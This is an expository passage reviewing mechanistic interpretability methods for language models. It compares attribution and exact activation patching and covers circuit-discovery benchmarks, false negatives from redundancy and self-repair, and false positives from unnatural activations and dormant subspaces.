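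The five-step correction works very well for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama, but leaves large errors on factual recall, where the corrupted prompts contain a random token. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. The correction's main advantage over integrated gradients is that it uses less compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that running integrated gradients separately for each head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model, while their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

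They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. In the saturated example the score is about 4, well above their suggested warning threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half.

Zhang and Wang ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI, and attribution patching missed one of the top 20 found by exact patching. Head 4.11 came 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. It is one of the two previous token heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped, although Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate token head. The reliability score flagged head 4.11, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Attribution patching found the other 19 heads, so it was still a good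 screen.

### Agreement about the largest effects

A small transformer gave much worse results. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained five copies of a two-layer model to track nested brackets, then compared each component's attribution score with the change in loss from replacing that component's output with its average. After training converged, the correlation was negative in three copies (−0.22, −0.19 and −0.63) and positive in the other two (0.11 and 0.59). In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation was 0.05.

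McCann attributes this to training, which brings the loss near a minimum where the gradient is small and mostly noise, while a large change to an activation still raises the loss. This explanation is plausible, but the toy correlations cover only ten components each and the Pythia correlation covers only six layers. It also applies most directly to the loss, because training does not minimise a logit difference. Integrated gradients reached a correlation of 0.98 in Pythia-70m, though McCann points out that agreement is nearly guaranteed when only the component under test moves along the path.

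Attribution patching did much better on a far larger model. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B completes abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B, and compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching of single heads. The effect sizes agreed closely (Pearson correlation 0.983), but the full rankings agreed only moderately (Spearman correlation 0.60). The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

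The rank correlation is probably lower because most heads have little effect, as in the comparison of noising and denoising. The estimates were good enough for finding the strongest heads, but about 13 of the 150 heads with the largest exact effects were missing from the estimated top 150. Pinier and colleagues also caution that this check on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy in the 16 others they studied.

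### Comparing methods by the circuits they find

The MIB benchmark tests the circuit that a method's scores produce, rather than comparing each score with an exact effect. Mueller and colleagues use each method's scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They ablate everything outside each circuit and measure how much of the model's logit difference remains. Plotting this against circuit size gives a curve, and the method's result is the area between that curve and a perfect circuit's, so 0 is best. They also train a model to contain a known IOI circuit and measure how well each method separates the circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

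| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too costly |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
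| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG-inputs performed best on average. Exact patching was best for GPT-2 small but did badly for Qwen-2.5. On the known circuit, it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they had to run it on fewer examples, since it was so slow, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. A method can therefore produce a better circuit than exact patching without measuring single-edge effects more accurately. Circuits built from whole nodes are at a disadvantage, since including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

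*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) also found that edges did better than nodes. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a judgement towards it. The researchers put a sentence about a slot machine, containing a low or high number, before each of 100 numerical questions with nine possible answers. Control prompts replaced the number with a string of X's. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers measured the logit of the correct answer minus that of the answer matching the irrelevant number.

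Owusu and colleagues score each method by the area under the recovery curve, where higher is better. Across the four models and both kinds of anchor, attribution patching of nodes scored 0.36 to 0.67, EAP 0.84 to 0.96, and EAP-IG-inputs 0.92 to 0.97. Adding integrated gradients to EAP raised the score in seven of eight comparisons. They conclude that paths between components explain anchoring better than isolated components. But edges also score higher than nodes across the MIB tasks, so the advantage may come from edges being smaller units than nodes rather than from anything particular to anchoring.

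They also tested whether a circuit from one version of a model works in another. With 5% of edges retained, a circuit for low anchors in Qwen2.5-7B recovered 0.917 of the effect in that model. A circuit chosen from the instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow instructions, recovered only 0.291. Circuits from the two versions shared about two thirds of their edges, so the edges that differ can evidently matter a great deal.

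### How much circuits vary

The estimates also depend on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores in GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they approximated the scores with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To test how this affects the circuits, they then drew 100 samples of prompts with replacement from each dataset and reran the search on each sample. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average over three small models and three tasks was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. Newly generated datasets gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80. It is unclear why resampling the same prompts produces less overlap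 than generating new ones, since new datasets also contain sampling noise.

This variation complicates comparisons like the one in the anchoring study, where Owusu and colleagues found Jaccard indices of 0.49 to 0.55 between the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits of the same model. Some of that difference could be sampling noise, though their models and circuit sizes differ from those of Méloux and colleagues. Repeating the search on resampled prompts for each anchor would show how much is noise.

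Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of seven configurations for IOI produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical one. But these circuits contained just 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how much good circuits would vary. Whether several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour is a separate question, since that could be true even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

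### What a near-zero score permits

A near-zero approximate score is a good reason to test other components first. Exact patching of the few hundred highest-scoring components is feasible in many models, so the approximation only has to include most of the important components in that group.

To exclude a component, researchers need a limit on the error of that component's score. Zhang and Wang derive one from the second-order term and the fastest rate at which the curvature changes along the patch. Researchers can only estimate that rate. When Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each patch, the resulting limit on the remainder held for 82% of component and prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

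The second-order term can also be zero when the effect is large. If M(a) = max(0, a) and a patch moves a from −1 to 2, the exact effect is 2. The first and second derivatives at −1 are zero, so attribution patching and its one-step correction both estimate the effect as zero.

Spot checks of low-scoring edges help, but they can't rule out a whole missed circuit. Suppose a researcher exactly patches 300 randomly chosen low-scoring edges and finds no effect above some minimum size. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of low-scoring edges could still have an effect above that size. In GPT-2 small, that is roughly 320 edges, nearly five times as many as ACDC kept for the greater-than task.

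Exact patching takes a lot of compute mainly when it has to cover the whole graph, so testing a single named head takes much less. With 300 prompt pairs, patching one head in both directions takes 1,200 forward passes, including the unpatched runs. A claim that head 4.11 has no effect on IOI should therefore rest on exact patching, even if the head's approximate score is zero.

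## Why can a head that matters show no effect?

Exact patching removes the error of a gradient estimate, but a head can have an exact effect of zero and still contribute to the model's output. The patch may leave out the information the head carries, averaging over prompts may hide the effect, or other components may make up for the loss.

### Patches that leave the information in place

In the simplest case, a head that matters shows no effect because the two prompts don't differ in what it responds to. For example, swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout an IOI prompt leaves the repeated name as the second name in the sentence. The induction heads pass on that position, so they should send much the same signal in both runs. This is probably why noising missed all four induction heads when Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names.

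A head that matters can also show no effect if the researcher patches it at the wrong token. The induction heads write their signal at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads read it from there. A researcher who patched every head only at the final "to" would find the name movers but miss the induction heads, because their signal would still be intact.

Finally, the patched unit can be too small. A model may store the same variable in several directions of the residual stream, so that deleting one of them removes nothing the model needs. Researchers often find a direction with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a variable from a weighted sum of the activations. They then delete it:

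h′ = h − (h · w)w

where h is the activation vector and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. If the model still does the task, they may conclude that it doesn't use the variable.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example of why this doesn't follow. Let h = (y, y), which holds the variable y twice, and suppose the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the altered vector reads y perfectly from the second copy. The model's performance doesn't change if later layers use the second copy, but it collapses if they use the first, even though y is still available. A large drop is therefore ambiguous too.

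To test this on real networks, Jiang trained small four-layer models on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s (parity), composing permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The models included transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, which carries a running state instead of using attention. After Jiang deleted one direction and trained a new probe, accuracy was within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of 60 trained models.

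Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or the count reached 100. The table gives the results for the transformers, whose residual stream has 128 dimensions. The loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappeared.

| Task | Directions deleted | Loss from deleting the probes' directions | Loss from deleting as many random directions |
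|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 on average | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Permutations | 96 on average | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Bracket depth | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |

On parity and permutations, deleting a single direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9% in any architecture. Those small losses were clearly false negatives, because the probes decoded the answer itself at the last layer, and everything the model outputs has to pass through that layer. For the same reason, the large losses are weak evidence about whether erasure would work as well for an intermediate variable earlier in a model.

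Erasure was less complete in larger models, where only 4 of 16 erasures reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. In Pythia-160M, which Jiang fine-tuned on parity, deleting 256 of 768 directions removed 71% of the above-chance accuracy, compared with 2.4% for random directions. The drop varied widely between training runs.

Even a complete erasure covers only what a linear probe can read. In one of the four small Mamba models trained on parity, the probe fell to chance after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task. The ablation was at the last layer, so the answer must have survived in some non-linear form. A new probe trained after an ablation can therefore show that the information remains, but its failure doesn't show that the information is gone.

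### Effects that disappear in the average

Suppose a head promotes whichever name comes first in the sentence. On IOI prompts where "Mary" is the correct answer, the head adds 1 to the logit difference if the prompt starts with "Mary and John" and subtracts 1 if it starts with "John and Mary". In a balanced set of prompts, its average effect is zero, although it changes the output every time. Averaging the effects separately for each name order would reveal the head. Averaging their absolute values would too, but would also give a positive score to a head whose effects were pure noise.

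Averaging can also hide a rare effect, even if nothing cancels out. A head that adds one logit on 2% of tokens and nothing elsewhere has an average effect of 0.02 logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that large direct effects are rare, so for many of their measurements they looked at each head only on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the right answer. This makes a head's role easier to see, but the results don't describe its typical contribution.

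### Several causes of the same effect

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces many false negatives to the counterfactual definition of a cause that interpretability researchers usually assume, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Philosophers have long known that this definition has trouble with redundant causes. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, either rock alone would have broken the bottle. Neither throw therefore counts as a cause under the definition, even though the rocks broke the bottle. This is called overdetermination, and it also occurs in OR gates.

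This can happen in a network when a component's response levels off. Suppose neurons A₁ and A₂ each send 0.9 to a neuron B whose output cannot exceed 1. When both are active, B outputs 1. Ablating either one lowers B's output only to 0.9, but ablating both lowers it to 0. Two neurons can overlap like this without having the same function. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both promote the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two may always be active together, but a more varied set would include questions that activate only one of them.

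It is unclear how often exact overdetermination occurs in language models. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. Mueller also notes that the effects of redundant components usually add up, so each component's share can be measured. For example, MLPs 1 and 2 in the greater-than circuit overlap, but each had a clear effect alone.

Preemption is a different kind of redundancy. Suzy's rock now arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The second cause is real but has no effect while the first is working. For example, let

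b = s(1 − a)

y = a + b

where a is the component that normally produces the output y, b is a backup, and s is a signal that the output is needed. Both a and s are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Run | a | s | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with b noised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with b denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
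| Clean, with a ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with a and b ablated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because b is 0 in both runs, patching it in either direction replaces 0 with 0. Combining noising with denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate, but it doesn't help here. The backup appears only after a researcher ablates a, when b rises to 1 and keeps y at 1. Ablating b as well brings y to 0.

In this example, ordinary ablation misses both a and its backup, b, because b replaces a completely and y never changes. Denoising a reveals it by raising y from 0 to 1 in the corrupted run. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the working component and miss only its backup. This is true when the backup is only partial, as it usually seems to be in language models.

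Mueller also recommends forcing inactive components to take high values. Setting b to 1 in the corrupted run would raise y to 1, even though b is not 1 in either original run. This would show that b can produce the output, but not that the model uses b when a fails.

### Causes of a cause

Ablation can also miss a component that helps to build something the output depends on. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. The boulder both endangers the hiker and warns them, and these opposite effects on survival cancel.

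Certain conditions, which Mueller takes from Joseph Halpern's work on causality, guarantee that the dependence carries through from A to C. In one version, A must be able to produce every value that B can take, and every route from A to C must pass through B. Neurons and attention heads rarely meet these conditions, because each receives input from many components and the residual stream provides many routes around it. The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too large to explain much.

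Mueller shows the practical consequence in Pythia-70M, which predicts 4 when given a numbered list that has reached 3. Marks and colleagues had earlier mapped this behaviour using sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into features people can often interpret. Their circuit included a succession feature, which promotes the next item in a sequence, in the attention output of layer 3. But the feature had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't explain how the model computes it.

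Mueller repeated the search with one change, measuring effects on the succession feature instead of on the logits. The new circuit contained features in layer 0 that respond to particular numbers, features in layer 1 that respond to sequences of numbers, and features in layer 2 that respond only to increasing sequences. A parallel path led from features that respond to commas to features that respond only to commas within lists of numbers. The original search had missed these features because it kept only those with a large enough effect on the final answer.

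This is a single case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. The new circuit also contained features that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the sample of text more than the general ability to count. Measuring effects on intermediate targets therefore finds more of the causes, but also more irrelevant features. Mueller proposes using more varied prompts, so that features tied to one kind of text have smaller average effects.

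### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The reserve example has a rough counterpart in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers and looked for other heads that now had a direct effect on the logit difference. They called the eight heads that passed their 2% threshold "backup name movers", although only four of them behave much like name movers.

If those four are true backups, ablating them should do more damage once the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, have nearly the same effect with or without the name movers, differing by at most 0.02. Some of the other backup heads do show the expected increase. The noising effect of 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of 11.2 rises from −0.36 to 0.24, which means 11.2 goes from hurting the task to helping it.

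Head 9.0's position in the model is a reason to doubt its label. It is in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so changes to those heads cannot affect its output. Its effect on the logits could still change, because later components and the final normalisation step may treat the same output differently.

These results don't directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who replaced the name movers with average activations and measured only the direct effects of the other heads. But these results do suggest that the name "backup" reflects how researchers found these heads more than what all of them do. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model too.

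McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Then they measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more.

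Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs, which had been lowering the score of the preferred answer in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. There was little sign of another attention layer taking over.

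The results also weaken Wang and colleagues' suggestion that backups might come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show that ablating a component can have no effect for two different reasons. Let y = x + f, where y is the model's output, x is the component's output, normally equal to some input value u, and f is a later component's output. If f = −x, the later component cancels whatever x contributes, and y is always 0. If f is 0 while x is intact and u when x is removed, the later component replaces the lost contribution, and y is always u. Only in the second case does the model's output normally come from x.

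### How general is self-repair?

Factual prompts and names are narrow tests, and ablating a whole layer is a large disturbance. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text, including Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3. On average, the model partly repaired the loss of many heads, especially those in later layers, but ablating them still caused a small drop.

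Averages are a poor guide to individual tokens. When the same head was ablated, the model restored little of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, such as head 14 of layer 20 in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablation.

Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. The first is LayerNorm, the normalisation step that divides the final residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

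(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5, and the stream shrinks enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.03, the logit falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though no component has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this process offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. They treat the figure as rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100%. Setting negative values to zero also raises the average.

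The second cause is a small number of MLP neurons that oppose a head's contribution and oppose it less when the head is ablated, as in Chinchilla. In a layer of Llama-7B with 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined, but it was not the same neuron on every prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, any given neuron was among the ten that compensated most on at most 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation.

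### Is compensation already there before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is one explanation after all. On their account, the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the clean run. Ablation weakens the signal they oppose, so their opposition weakens too.

To test this, they varied the strength of the signal instead of only removing it. They asked four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. If a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, setting it to a value v gives a dose of

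λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 is the clean run, 0 is the neutral midpoint, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement.

Zero ablation can give a dose far from 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, gives a dose of 0, but setting it to 0 gives a dose of −3, which pushes the neuron three times as far past the midpoint as the false statement does. Since the dose depends on the activations in each pair, the same ablation can remove the signal on one prompt and strongly reverse it on another.

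The researchers then measured how much later neurons and attention-output directions supported the right answer at each dose. They fitted a straight line to the results:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at the neutral midpoint, and the slope γ measures how the contribution depends on the core. A counterweight is a component with a negative slope, and a relay is one with a positive slope. One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B has a fitted line of −0.393 − 0.398λ. It lowers the right answer's margin by 0.79 in the clean run and by 0.39 at the midpoint, and has almost no effect at a dose of −1. An ordinary ablation study would record the rise from −0.79 to −0.39, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the neuron had started to help.

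Of 81 directions downstream of the core, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly failed the statistical test, so their role is unresolved. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

Ahmad and colleagues ran a similar test on the IOI heads, varying the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the line, all with negative slopes. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by head 11.2 at −0.127. The slopes for 10.1 and 10.10 were close to zero, which agrees with the finding that these two heads barely act as backups. Most of the compensation in this circuit therefore seems to come from head 10.7 suppressing the correct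 name less.

The evidence for a pre-existing relationship is good but narrow in scope. The main experiments cover one task at one answer position, and the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits. The IOI results are also somewhat fragile: when the researchers left the clean dose out of the fit, a head that the intervention cannot reach passed the test for a real slope, and two reachable heads failed it.

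The results also don't establish that the response is exactly linear. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a quadratic curve through the same three doses had about one sixth of the line's error at the held-out doses. Each point is also an average over hundreds of prompt pairs, so it could rise smoothly even if a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose on each prompt. Rushing and Nanda found large differences between individual tokens, so this possibility needs a direct test.

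A negative slope doesn't by itself show opposition in the clean run, either. In the reserve example, b adds 1 − a to the output whenever s is 1, which is a straight line with a negative slope, yet b contributes nothing in the clean run. A counterweight that is already at work differs from a reserve in its contribution at full dose, which is negative for the Mistral neuron and zero for b.

The two accounts also differ on how much normalisation contributes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it, while Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30%. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments disturb the model differently. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on a matched statement may barely change the length of the residual stream, while replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text usually shortens it. A fixed opposition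 could therefore explain much of the compensation on the true/false task, and normalisation could explain a larger share under other ablations. So far, the evidence better supports fixed opposition as a common mechanism than as the only one.

Researchers can detect a counterweight in the clean run because ablating it improves the answer. A true reserve has no effect in that run, so they can find it only after disabling the component it would replace.

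## Why can a head show an effect without carrying the mechanism?

Replacing a head's activation can change the output for reasons unrelated to the head's normal role. The new activation may disrupt later layers, or it may activate a pathway to the output that the model doesn't ordinarily use. In either case the effect is real, but concluding that the head carries the mechanism would be a false positive.

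### Damage from unnatural activations

Training adapts later layers to the activations that earlier layers normally produce, and ablation can give later layers activations they don't normally receive. Suppose a head outputs x = 1 on half of all prompts and x = −1 on the rest, and the next layer computes x². The result is always 1, so it doesn't matter which value the head outputs. Zero ablation changes the result to 0, and so does mean ablation, because the mean of 1 and −1 is 0, which the head never outputs. Resample ablation replaces x with 1 or −1, so it correctly shows no effect.

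*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also uses a constant, but chooses the one that reduces the model's performance least. In this example the constant would be 1 or −1, and the measured effect would again be zero.

Resampling has a different weakness. It inserts an output that the head really produces, but for a different prompt from the one the rest of the model is processing. Suppose the head outputs 1 or −1, a second head always outputs the same value, and the next layer multiplies the two. The product is always 1, so it carries no information about the prompt, yet resampling one head turns it into −1 half of the time. Replacing that head's output with a constant wouldn't keep the product at 1 for every prompt either.

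Resampling also makes larger changes than mean ablation. If a head's output has variance σ² around its mean, replacing it with the mean gives an average squared change of σ², while replacing it with an independent sample gives 2σ². The typical change is √2 times as large, so resampling should do some extra damage whatever the head does.

Unnatural activations are not always a problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless cases from those that involve a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affects behaviour under the intervention. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to detect the harmful cases automatically. It measures how far a patched activation a lies from the component's usual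 activations, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The software flags activations with D above 2, and classifies a flagged component as harmful if its patching effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. But for normally distributed activations with 64 dimensions, D is typically about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every natural activation unless the software adjusts for dimension. A large effect also doesn't show that the patch worked through an unnatural route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a way to test such detectors. It modifies a real model by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so researchers know which interventions succeed by the wrong mechanism and can score detectors against them.

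### Would any change of the same size do as much damage?

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) measured how much of an ablation's effect comes just from disturbing the model at a sensitive point. They mainly studied an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, and they ablated whole blocks rather than single heads.

Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds the vector Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. For comparison, Kousar and Zia added Δ with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They defined a block's content effect as the damage from the real ablation minus the average damage from ten shuffled vectors.

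In the smallest MambaVision model, shuffled vectors lowered accuracy about as much as ablation did. For the block that looked most important, ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points and shuffled vectors by 1.29. Across the 12 blocks, the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Ranking these blocks by ablation damage therefore mostly shows where the model is fragile.

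Two vision transformers without Mamba layers gave different results. The table's content share is the typical size of the content effect, in either direction, divided by the typical damage, after correcting for noise.

| Model | Average damage per block (percentage points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
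| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

MambaVision's content effects are small partly because ablating its blocks does little damage, and relative to that damage the effects are similar to Swin-T's. The measure also counts blocks where the shuffled vector did more harm than the real ablation, so DeiT-Small's 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the damage comes from lost content. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small, so it isn't a neutral disturbance. A second comparison, which flipped the signs of random entries but kept their sizes, gave the same overall result for MambaVision-T.

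Blocks that look unimportant alone can matter as a group. Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowered performance by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 points for shuffled vectors that kept the alignment between blocks.

These results don't establish how much of the damage from ablating a language model's heads is generic. Measuring this would require the same comparison on those heads, with the metric of interest. Some IOI results rule out a purely generic explanation. Random disturbance should mostly pull the difference between two names' logits towards zero, but patching the S-inhibition heads reversed it almost completely.

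### A direction that works by the wrong route

Patching a head's whole output inserts a vector that the head can produce. Researchers also patch along single directions, to locate one variable within an activation. If a and b are the activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length one, patching from b into a gives

a′ = a + ((b − a) · v) v

so only the part along v changes. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that this can have the intended effect even when the model doesn't normally use v.

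A patch along v works only if activations along v differ between the prompts and changing them affects the output. But v can be the sum of two directions that each have only one of these properties. Activations along the first, called the disconnected direction, differ between the prompts but don't affect the output. The second, called the dormant direction, can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching along v uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

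In a toy example, a network copies its input x using three hidden units, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The unit h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ does the copying. These are the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| What is patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
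| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch leaves h₃ unchanged and produces the right answer by setting h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 on every real input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but apparently does not help pass on the position of the repeated name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent, to find a direction in the MLP's hidden layer that would transfer this position between prompts. They then removed the part of that direction in the nullspace of the MLP's output matrix (the set of directions the matrix maps to zero). The hidden layer has 3,072 neurons and the output has 768 dimensions, so the nullspace has at least 2,304 dimensions.

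The comparison used a direction learned in the residual stream after layer 8, minus the part that the name movers' query matrices map to zero. A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

| What is patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, nullspace part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
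| The MLP's whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, nullspace part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction has a much larger effect than the whole layer that contains it, and most of that effect depends on activity that cannot reach the output. The residual-stream direction has neither problem. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such an effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about the task.

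They found a stronger version of the result with facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they learned a direction that made the model respond to the first fact's prompt with the second fact's answer. Patching along these directions often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they removed the nullspace part, and patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect.

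They expect the problem to be common because circuits often contain heads that pass a signal to each other through the residual stream, bypassing an uninvolved MLP between them. The MLP's hidden layer usually still contains a trace of the signal, and its output matrix can write almost any vector to the residual stream. This argument is informal, and the evidence for it comes from two tasks in two related models.

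### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the paper it responds to.

Wu and colleagues argue that the nullspace test can reject a correct direction. In the toy network, the direction for h₃ alone is (0, 0, 1), which also has a component in the nullspace. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

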